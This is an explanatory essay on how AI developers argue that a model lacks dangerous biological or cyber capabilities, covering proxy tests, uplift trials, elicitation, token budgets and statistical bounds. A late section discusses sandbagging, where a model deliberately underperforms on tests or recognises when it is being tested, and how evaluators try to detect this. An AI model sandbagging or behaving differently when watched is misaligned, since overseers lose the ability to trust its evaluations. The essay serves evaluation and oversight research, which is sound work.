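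*Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* supports this view with interviews about the first laboratory synthesis of poliovirus. Even virologists who knew the experimental system found the work very challenging and slow to repeat. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* calls it a "myth" that amateur biology could offer terrorists the knowledge, tools and equipment they need. Aum Shinrikyo's failures also suggest that money and scientific training aren't enough, though those failures involved releasing a weapon as well as making one.

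In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that tacit knowledge is not a dependable barrier. They break technical success into elements that a model can describe in words, and argue that know-how is no longer tacit once someone has put it into words. Their main historical case is a Norwegian ultranationalist with no formal scientific training, who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. He relied heavily on online sources and had to solve unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 about recreating poliovirus, which the sceptics also discuss, and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons.

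This conclusion goes further than their evidence. The conversations show that the models could explain the work, but not that a novice could follow the explanation in a laboratory. One bomber's success doesn't reveal how many similar people tried and failed, and skill in chemistry may not carry over to work with viruses. The sceptics' evidence is also limited, because their interviews date from before chatbots could help with laboratory problems and show that the work was difficult, not impossible. The best way to settle the dispute is to watch novices in a laboratory, as one randomized trial has done.

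Hands-on skill could remain the hardest step even if Brent and McKelvey are largely right. Suppose a novice has a 0.02 chance of completing the laboratory work alone and a 0.1 chance with a model that helps him correct mistakes. Most novices would still fail at this step, but the upper bound on the chance of completing the whole route is five times as high. A developer who relies on this bottleneck therefore has to show how much the model raises the chance, not just that laboratory work is difficult.

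### Harms that come from volume

A model can also increase the damage without making attackers more skilled, which does not count as uplift under the cyber template. Such harms have no bottleneck, because attackers can already do every step. For example, an amateur can write a fraudulent email, send it and collect the money without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues call an increase in the speed and scale of attacks "throughput uplift". They distinguish it from "capability uplift", which lets people carry out attacks that were previously too sophisticated for them. In early 2025, they judged that AI mainly gave attackers throughput uplift.

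Murray and colleagues estimate yearly harm from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Suppose 100 fraudsters each make 50 attempts a year, 2 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $10,000. The expected loss is 100 × 50 × 0.02 × $10,000, or $1 million. If a model lets each fraudster make ten times as many attempts, the loss rises to $10 million, although nobody has become more skilled. The 2 per cent bound on each attempt still holds, but it doesn't limit the total loss. Even doubling each of the four factors would raise the loss sixteenfold.

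The factors can also affect each other. If people receive ten times as many fraudulent emails, they may become more suspicious, and the success rate may fall. Multiplying the old success rate by the new number of attempts would then overstate the harm.

Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed to the increase in risk across their nine scenarios, and that none dominated. Their experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about the probability of success. A developer who wanted to rule out harms of scale would have to estimate the quantities experts are least sure of.

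The tests would have to measure how much an attack costs as well as whether it succeeds. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest recording how long a model takes compared with people or other tools, and how well it can repeat a task against many targets. A developer could then claim that the model does not cut the cost of a given attack by more than, say, half. But a model that quickly writes good emails for honest customers will probably fail this test for email fraud, because fraudsters can use the same ability. The developer would then need safeguards, such as blocking accounts that produce thousands of similar messages, or a separate argument that society can tolerate the extra harm.

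## Choosing test tasks that stand in for the harm

Once the developer has found a bottleneck, they need a proxy task to test whether the model can get past it. The argument relies on the model failing this task, so any model that could do the harm must also be able to pass. The proxy should therefore be easier than the real task, and passing it need not show that a model could do the harm.

### Tests that are too hard or merely different

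The pass mark is part of the proxy, along with the questions. A harder test makes the model more likely to fail, but failure shows little about inability if people who can do the work would fail too. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory work with viruses. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) report that expert virologists with internet access score an average of 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. Suppose a developer sets the pass mark at 60 per cent and its model scores 40. The developer can't conclude that the model is unable to help with such work, because the average expert would also fail, and experts can do the work. If the pass mark were 15 per cent, failure would be much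 stronger evidence of inability.

Other tests measure something different from the real task, though they are no harder. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find errors that the test's designers put into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg point out that an attacker can look up the correct protocol, so a model that fails the test might still be useful to him. They also note that models do worse on the virology questions when picking every correct statement from a list than when answering in their own words. An attacker would want the answer in words, so the list format could make a model look less helpful than it is.

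Goemans and colleagues describe two ways to justify using a test task as a proxy for finding software flaws. The task may resemble a step in the risk model, or success at it may strongly predict success at tasks essential to that step. The second justification is weaker here because, even if the two skills went together in every past model, a new model with different training could have the dangerous skill without the tested one.

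Barnett and Thiergart raise a similar worry in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A model that answers 60 per cent of a standard set of security questions correctly will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but its score may not predict how well it would carry out real attacks, which aren't drawn from the set. They add that a model that only just fails every test of a component skill might learn what it lacks from material in its prompt. One remedy, which Clymer and colleagues suggest, is to test easier versions of each task, because a model that fails those too is further from being able to do the original task.

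### Question sets, agent tasks and human trials

Question sets are usually the cheapest tests, because a computer marks the answers and testers can reuse the questions on the next model or a competitor's. By Ho and Berg's count, question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological tests in mid-2025, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. They are the least realistic tests, because nobody has to carry out a task. A low score can still be good evidence of inability, since a model that doesn't know the basic facts about a weapon is unlikely to guide anyone through making it.

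Automated agent tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, take more work to build and run, but they require the model to act, notice its mistakes and carry on. Goemans and colleagues want developers to include them because a technically skilled attacker could build an agent around the model, and that agent might be more capable than the attacker using a chat window. If the agent fails, the developer learns that the model could not do the task in that environment with that scaffold, but a person working with the model might still succeed.

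Trials with human participants measure uplift directly, but they are expensive and hard to do well. When participants fail, the result is also harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the participants may not have known how to get help from it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this second problem. The study compared novices who had access to several models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the models often did even better on their own. On one set of molecular biology questions,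 models alone scored 49 per cent and novices with models scored 25 per cent. The samples were small, with ten people doing the written tasks and 47 the coding tasks, but a developer who had run only the human trial would have badly underestimated what the models could do.

A trial can also hide uplift by giving every participant information that a model would have helped them find. In a virus-design task, Zhang and colleagues gave all the volunteers the published paper on the method. Those without models scored 58 per cent and those with models scored 53, a difference too small to matter. The researchers suspect that supplying the paper made the task a test of reading rather than of searching the literature, although they also accidentally left out part of the instructions. For an inability claim, it is prudent to test the model both alone and with people, and to rely on the higher result.

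### Tying scores to human skill

To interpret a score, the developer has to know how people of a given skill, such as the non-experts and apprentices in the cyber template, would do on the same test. If non-experts solve four exercises out of thirty and apprentices solve twelve, the developer can set a limit below twelve for the number a non-expert solves with the model's help. Where the developer can't test such people, Goemans and colleagues would accept experts' estimates of how those people would score.

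These baselines depend on the test conditions. The experts in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Some would presumably have done better with a day, so a model that beats them might not beat experts who have more time.

Volunteers also differ from real attackers in their motives and practical constraints, as Goemans and colleagues mention, and Ho and Berg add that a real attempt could last much longer than a study. If the apprentices who set the baseline don't try hard, the threshold will be too low, and the developer may give up a sound inability claim. Low effort from the novices in an uplift trial is more dangerous, because the model will seem less helpful than it would be to a determined attacker, and the developer may keep an unsound claim. Goemans and colleagues accept that a shortage of reliable data from human trials makes an inability case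 less credible.

Developers don't always explain where their thresholds come from. Anthropic ran a trial to measure how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. It reported that people with only the internet scored 25 per cent, and it treated a fivefold increase as a sign of significant additional risk. As Ho and Berg point out, five times 25 per cent is 125 per cent, and Anthropic did not publish the range of the scale. If the scale stopped at 100 per cent, no model could have reached the threshold.

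### A trial in a physical laboratory

The most direct evidence on whether chatbots give novices laboratory skills comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly gave 77 of them access to both the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions and answers.

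From June to August 2025, the volunteers worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory equipped for moderately hazardous organisms. Their five tasks together modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they made was only a carrier for a gene that makes cells glow green. The organisers stated the goals but supplied no protocols, and the volunteers had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

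The main measure was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with access to models (5.2 per cent) did so, compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

Models seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Because so few people finished, the researchers ran an extra analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that models increased success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore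 have made novices somewhat worse or more than doubled their success, and there was an 85.5 per cent chance that they helped at all.

The trial was too small for its main result to prove that models gave no uplift. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, and a survey of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The pooled estimate is more useful to a developer because it makes a fivefold gain on a typical task look unlikely, at least for these novices and these models.

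The results also bear on the dispute about tacit knowledge. More than half of the people with no model and no teacher managed to grow cells, a task thought to need a mentor because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than the organisers had expected. In the DNA task, volunteers with a model placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things, because the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. These errors may be why the gain was so much smaller than on the computer-based problems, since a novice often can't tell when a model is wrong.

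The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the organisers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not require the volunteers to combine them into one project. It was also harder in some ways, because the volunteers had only eight weeks, could not study the subject at home and could not ask other people for help. Two in five of the volunteers with access to models never uploaded an image to one. More practised users might have got more out of the models, although the volunteers who used them most did no better at growing cells.

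The trial also involved only novices, so it can't show how much a model would help a trained biologist. It predates every model released in 2026, and the volunteers got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". A developer who cites the trial for a newer model has to give a separate reason to think the newer model is no more helpful than those of mid-2025.

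### What developers' biological tests measure

Ho and Berg looked into biological testing at eight AI companies in June 2025. They found no published information on whether four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had run any tests. The other four described many of their tests so briefly that outsiders could not tell what the scores meant. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details could help an attacker, but Ho and Berg doubt that this explains why companies leave out the range of a score or how hard they tried to elicit the ability. They would put more trust in outside testers, who have less reason to find a low risk.

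The public question sets varied in quality. Ho and Berg thought many questions in WMDP, a set on hazardous knowledge, resembled a science quiz. They considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative because it covers practical problems with viruses. Yet none of the tests they reviewed properly covered hands-on skill or the difficulty of getting a laboratory, the obstacles that sceptics stress most. They concluded that high scores were not strong evidence that amateurs could make biological weapons with a model's help. Low scores would have been reassuring, but by then the leading models no longer scored low on most of the public sets.

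Another mistake is treating one kind of score as a substitute for another. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve commercial models three kinds of test on chemistry and biology. One measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Another measured how well a model kept refusing over five rounds of pressure from an automated attacker. The last measured harm, meaning how usable a model's answers were when it complied. Across the models, the correlations between these scores ranged from 0.326 to 0.557, too weak for one to replace another. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same knowledge score, but their refusal scores differed by 29.7 points out of 100.

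Refusal scores can't support an inability claim, which has to hold without safeguards, and they can also distort a combined score. Jin and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying how often a model complies by how harmful its answers are when it does:

- Claude Opus 4.8 complied with 82 per cent of the requests, and its answers averaged 77.96 for harm, so its expected harm was 63.93.
- GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, complied with every request, and its answers averaged 69.60, so its expected harm was also 69.60.

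Claude Opus 4.8 looks safer by the combined score, although its answers were more harmful. Nearly all of its missing answers were empty replies. Jin and colleagues attribute these to a filter outside the model, and such a filter would not protect anyone if the weights leaked.

All twelve models had harm scores within 8.6 points of each other, even though the oldest dated from 2023 and the newest from 2026. Either newer models' answers are little more dangerous than older ones', or the score barely reflects the difference. A language model marked the answers and scored them 18.4 points higher than three human experts did. In the knowledge test, only 304 of the 3,773 questions concerned specific hazards and the rest covered general science, so a model could do well without knowing much about weapons.

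### When models pass

A model that passes a well-chosen proxy may still be unable to do the harm, because the proxy was meant to be easier. Similarly, a student who passes the written exam for a pilot's licence may be unable to land a plane. But once the model passes, the developer needs other evidence that the ability is missing to support the inability claim.

A test is *saturated* when models of very different ability all pass it, so that it no longer separates safe levels of capability from dangerous ones. How soon that happens depends on what the test is for. Anthropic described the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated because models had overtaken the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time, by OpenAI's o3, was only 43.8 per cent. That leaves plenty of room to compare future models. But for an inability argument, the threshold matters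 more than the maximum score. If the threshold is the expert average of 22.1 per cent, a model that scores 43.8 per cent has already passed, and the test can't show that it lacks an expert's knowledge.

The developer can look for a harder proxy, but if the proxy is harder than the real task, failing it doesn't show that the model would fail the real task. As models improve, the gap between what they can already do and the harm itself shrinks, which leaves less room for a suitable proxy. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it could no longer clearly rule out the risk. To keep claiming inability, a developer may have to run laboratory trials, which are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, when the companies whose models they had tested were already selling newer ones.

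## Showing that the model was tested at full strength

A model may fail a proxy task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Only the first reason supports an inability claim. Goemans and colleagues therefore want developers to report the scores and show that their tests followed best practice.

In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a handicap can change a result. They studied AI agents that operate a smartphone for its owner, using 700 moments when the next tap could do harm. In one, the user has asked for a song, but downloading it requires a paid subscription. The agent can act safely by asking the user, act unsafely by paying, or do something useless, such as tapping somewhere irrelevant.

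On 200 of these cases, the researchers took the screenshots away from five models. The average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0 to 4.1 per cent, but safe actions also fell, from about 52 to 19 per cent, because the agents could no longer do much of anything. The average rate of no useful action rose from 35.3 to 77.0 per cent. Counting only the unsafe actions would therefore make the agents look about three times safer without screenshots. An inability argument based on this test would fail as soon as an attacker supplied the screenshots.

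### Elicitation step by step

METR (2024) published guidelines for bringing out a model's full ability. The guidelines are meant to produce a score that reflects what the model could do after plausible further improvement, without requiring testers to make all of those improvements. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

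The testers need a development set of tasks for improving the model and its scaffold, and a separate test set for measuring the result. If the model does much better on the development set, they may have fitted the scaffold too closely to those tasks, which may even have lowered the test score. The water-utility company could build ten extra exercises for development and keep its original thirty for the test.

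The next step is to remove refusals, because a model that refuses a task scores zero, just like one that can't do it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss. The released model scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to comply and trained it further in biology, it scored above human experts.

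METR also wants the model to have the best tools and scaffold available. At a minimum, it should be able to reason in writing before it acts, run commands and see the output, and keep track of a task too long for its memory. A developer with several versions of the model or scaffold should use whichever performs best.

Then the testers run the development tasks and read the transcripts to find out why the model failed. METR sorts the reasons into three groups and treats each differently:

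- A *spurious* failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The model may refuse, a bug may cut off its instructions, or it may submit an answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. Testers must correct every such failure, even on the test set. They can fix the problem and run the task again, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success.
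- A *real* failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model may reason incorrectly about a difficult technical idea. Testers should try to overcome these failures on the development set, but they let any that appear on the test set stand.
- A *tradeoff* has an easy fix for the task at hand that could cause trouble on other tasks. A model may check each step so carefully that it runs out of budget, but if testers tell it to hurry, it may make mistakes elsewhere. They can either treat the failure as spurious or look for a reasonable fix on the development set and accept what remains.

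Testers can stop once they have corrected all the spurious failures and addressed every other major type. If new types keep appearing as they fix the old ones, they can instead stop after addressing the five biggest causes of failure. This saves a lot of work, but a model that keeps failing in new ways may still have room to improve, so a developer who stops at this point should allow a wider margin.

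A developer that wants to release its model has little reason to look hard for spurious failures. METR addresses this by letting a third party read the transcripts and check that each failed run has an explanation. Testers may exclude or repeat runs that went wrong for a spurious reason, but if this significantly lowers the total score, METR considers it evidence that they are gaming the test. Low scores on easy tasks suggest that the elicitation went wrong.

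At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to dramatically improve the model's performance. Ideally, another team then tries to find one. This is a better check than the declaration, because testers who overlooked a good method could sign it honestly.

In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) says its researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix glaring failures, and try every prompting technique that might help. They report the methods that failed along with those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. AISI cites research that found gains from elicitation comparable to training with five to twenty times as much computing power. It describes elicitation as "part science, part craft". Methods that work for one model often work badly for another, so a developer can't assume that a scaffold built for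 an older model will bring out a new model's full abilities.

### Matching the effort to the attacker

Testers can't try everything, so they need to know how much effort the attacker in the claim would make. AISI points out that attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. A biology expert can write better questions than a novice and can tell which answers are wrong.

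Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* compares the testers' labour and skills with the attackers'. The testers stand in for the attackers, so they must be at least as capable. For example, a hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber all the terrorists who would act alone with the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. If the contractors can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either.

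The comparison is less favourable when the developer publishes the weights. Redwood Research doubts that any team could stand in for everyone who studies machine learning, because that community may find much better methods over time. The developer's margin has to cover enhancements invented after release.

When testers have more skill or resources than the claim requires, a model's failure is stronger evidence that it lacks the capability, but a success is harder to interpret. If the water-utility company's engineers get the model to pass only after months of expensive fine-tuning, they haven't shown that a data analyst with $1,000 could do the same. The analyst could still use a model fine-tuned this way, though, if someone else did the work and put the result online.

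### What fine-tuning can bring out

Clymer and colleagues' argument depends on the premise that fine-tuning reliably brings out an ability the model has. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this premise in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained small language models to do well when the prompt included a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then fine-tuned these models without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance returned. The main tasks were writing code, explaining errors in code, solving mathematics problems and answering multiple-choice questions.

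The researchers needed very few worked solutions when the solutions were good. A single solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks that called for a long answer, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Solutions from one subject often restored performance in others, even when the researchers had used a different password for each subject. Solutions from a subject in which they had hidden nothing worked less well.

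The quality of the solutions mattered more than the number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the model on solutions from a weaker model, its performance often stayed far below the level it reached with the password, however many solutions they used. They noted that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, because those tests relied on fine-tuning with demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

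The researchers also tried reinforcement learning without good solutions to train on, so they could only reward the model's correct answers. This recovered most of the ability to write and criticise code. It worked less well in mathematics, because the model was imitating one that was very bad at the subject, and so rarely produced a correct answer to reward. Clymer and colleagues had warned of this problem.

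These results support the premise for tasks that people can demonstrate well. They are weaker evidence about abilities that a model hides for some other reason, because the researchers trained their models specifically to do the tasks well when given the password, which may have made the ability easier to recover. In a toy experiment, unlocking an ability took two to four times as much data when models had learned to hide it from the start of training. The study also covers only abilities that some prompt could have revealed, so it can't show how much a model would gain from new tools or from a long training run that teaches it something new.

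A model trained to imitate human solutions might also do worse than one that works in its own way. Redwood Research mentions a research engineering test in which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. A developer who has both good solutions and a reliable way to mark answers should therefore use both methods and report the higher score.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

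In 2025, OpenAI did this on a much larger scale before it published the weights of gpt-oss. Publication would let anyone train the model further, so Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, and millions of dollars' worth of computing time. This attacker could collect data on the dangerous subject but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

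The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its performance on general tests. They then trained it to use a web browser and answer biology questions, including some on finding errors in laboratory protocols, its greatest weakness. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises and held back the professional-level ones for the final test.

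The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, that did not refuse. On OpenAI's four biological tests, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. On four further tests run with SecureBio, the two models did about equally well on average. Taking the most common answer from many copies of gpt-oss did not improve its results further. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss also did worse than o3.

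OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its risk framework at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training.

Few attackers could match this effort, which makes the result much stronger than a test of the released model would have been. But the comparison with o3 relies on OpenAI's judgement of o3, and if OpenAI had underestimated o3, it could have made the same mistake about gpt-oss. The cybersecurity tests also had no human baseline, though the researchers expected a professional to solve most of the exercises.

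OpenAI made a separate claim that gpt-oss added little to what people could already do with other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models, so they probably underestimated them. Better elicitation would have made the contribution of gpt-oss look smaller, which would have strengthened OpenAI's claim.

### Giving the model enough computing power

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Testers usually limit how many tokens a model can use on a task. This limit used to make little difference because models soon got stuck, but in March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that it now mattered. AISI and the security company Irregular gave recent models far larger token budgets than usual. The models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to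 50 million tokens.

A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The data analyst in the water-utility example has $1,000, so he could pay for about a hundred average runs. If the company stopped its model at 2.5 million tokens, it would test the model with less computing power than even this poorly funded attacker could buy.

A larger token budget can greatly reduce the margin between a model's result and the threshold. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which leading models succeed 80 per cent of the time. On AISI's cyber tasks, that length was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The water-utility company's model could do tasks that take a professional an hour, and the threshold was two days. If a larger budget raised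 the company's result by the same factor, the model could do seven-hour tasks, which would remove much of the margin.

A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are usually the ones closest to the threshold. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. In one AISI exercise, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

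The token limit can also distort forecasts. AISI's earlier estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete doubled every 4.7 months came from tests limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI later found that, for models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper with a limit of 50 million. A developer who used the trend from the lower limit to decide how long its claim would last could set the end date too late.

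McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for the same effect outside cybersecurity. They tested six models on software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with inference budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual. They ran each model five times on every task under each of two conditions. In one, the model was told whether each answer was right and could try again; in the other, it could revise its answer without that feedback. Larger budgets helped a lot on some tests and little on others, and newer models usually gained more from them than older ones.

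Feedback helped most on a set of difficult expert questions and on one of the software tests. An inability test should therefore give the model the feedback an attacker would get. Someone breaking into a network can usually see immediately whether a method has worked, but a novice in a laboratory may wait days to find out and may not understand the result.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends plotting the score against the number of tokens to decide when a token budget is large enough. If the score is still rising at the limit, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability. AISI found that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, but on a set of medical questions every model levelled off within the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a curve can also flatten because the testers limited the number of steps or the time,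 so a reviewer needs to know about those limits too.

Some curves may not flatten within any budget that testers can afford. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Irregular suggests looking for the budget at which the average cost of a success is lowest. This is sensible for saving money, but an attacker who needs only one success might keep paying beyond that point. Testing up to what the stated attacker could spend is safer for an inability claim. If the developer can't afford to match the spending of a well-funded state, it should limit the claim to weaker attackers.

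### Sandbagging and awareness of tests

This procedure assumes that the model tries to succeed. If it might sandbag, testers may not be able to determine whether it lacks the ability by reading more of its failed attempts. A model may also recognise when it is being tested and behave differently in use. Giving it more tools or tokens doesn't solve either problem.

Redwood Research distinguishes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, from other causes of underperformance. For example, a model may still have a general aversion to harmful tasks after being trained not to refuse them. Developers can probably remove this aversion by including some dangerous tasks in that training, because it would show up there. Sandbagging confined to a few important tests would be harder to remove.

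The essay describes three kinds of evidence that a model is not sandbagging. One is that the model is too poor at strategic reasoning to do it. Redwood Research thought the models of the time were barely capable of such reasoning, but noted that nobody had investigated this rigorously. A developer can't carry that judgement over to a newer model. This evidence is also somewhat circular, because a model capable of sandbagging could deliberately do badly on the test of strategic reasoning too.

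The developer can also check whether the model's scores fit the trend set by earlier models. A sudden drop on dangerous tasks would be suspicious. But progress on many abilities is uneven even when nothing is wrong, so a score that fits the trend is reassuring only where testers can predict scores well.

The remaining evidence comes from comparing the model's scores across tasks. Language models usually do better on tasks that people find easier, so a model that fails an easy task but passes a similar, harder one should be investigated further. This comparison works poorly for unfamiliar abilities, because nobody knows what score to expect.

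If these checks leave doubt, the developer can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. For this to remove sandbagging, the model must also underperform on the training tasks, and the training must penalise it for doing so. Both conditions can fail. There may be only a few dangerous tasks to train on, and they may differ from the tests in a way that affects whether the model sandbags. People may also be unable to demonstrate or recognise the model's best work, especially if it is better at the task than they are.

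Even with all this evidence, a developer can show only that hidden ability is unlikely. Greenblatt and colleagues say a model *possesses* an ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, and *exhibits* the ability if it performs well with the prompt it was given. Testers observe only what the model exhibits, so to prove that it does not possess an ability, they would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of.

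Testers can still measure how well they find hidden abilities. METR suggests trying the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are already known, or on a password-locked one. If the team can't recover an ability it knows is there, its failure to find one in the new model is weak evidence that none exists. Recovering the known ability is more encouraging, but a real model's hidden ability might be harder to recover.

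### What a reviewer should ask to see

- A description of the attacker in the claim, with evidence that the testers had at least as much skill, money and time.
- Scores for a version of the model trained not to refuse, and how often it still refused.
- A list of every model version, prompt and scaffold that the testers tried, with the scores and the reason for their final choice.
- The tools the model had, the feedback it received, and all limits on tokens, steps, time and cost.
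- A graph of the score against the token budget that reaches the amount the attacker could afford.
- The source, quality and number of the solutions used for fine-tuning, how closely the training tasks resembled the tests, and the scores before and after.
- An explanation of every failed run, with enough transcripts for an outsider to check whether the testers missed an easy fix.
- The reason the testers stopped, and how much their last few improvements had raised the score.
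- The results of the same procedure on a model whose abilities were already known.
- The evidence against sandbagging, including any scores that broke with earlier trends or with the model's results on similar tasks.
- A statement from the testers that they know of no easy way to raise the score much further, and the results of any independent team that tried.

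## Calculating what failed attempts prove

Even a model tested at its full ability can fail by chance. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average, a test of twenty attempts will miss the ability about four times in five, and an attacker may try far more than twenty times. After a run of failures, testers can calculate how high the true success rate might still be. The calculation assumes that the task suits the claim and that the testers brought out the model's full ability, and more attempts can't make up for a mistake in either assumption.

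### The bound for zero successes

Six of the water-utility company's thirty exercises would take a professional two days or more. The staff run the model ten times on each, and it fails all sixty times. Assume for now that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success, p. The chance of a single failure is 1 − p, so the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out every value of p that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value left is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

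p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For sixty failures, this 95 per cent upper bound is 4.9 per cent. When p is small, the bound is about 3/n, or 5 per cent here, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln(0.05) is close to −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

The bound means that the test can't rule out a success rate as high as 4.9 per cent, not that the model succeeds that often. It applies only under the conditions of the test, so it is consistent with the view in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluators can't establish upper bounds on capabilities.

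An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, his chance of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. At about $10 a run, the data analyst could afford a hundred attempts. Sixty failures can't rule out a success rate of 4.9 per cent, and at that rate he would have a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

To keep the attacker's chance of success below 5 per cent, the company has to show that p is below 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.051 per cent. This takes 5,841 failures in a row, or roughly 58 for each attempt he can make.

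| Failures in a row | Exact bound | 3/n | Attacker's chance in 100 attempts, at the exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | over 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 99% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% | 44% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% | 13% |
| 5,841 | 0.051% | 0.051% | 5% |

At $10 a run, 5,841 runs would cost about $58,000. A company that trains language models can probably afford that, but nobody could run a human trial on that scale.

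### Testing against a stated rate

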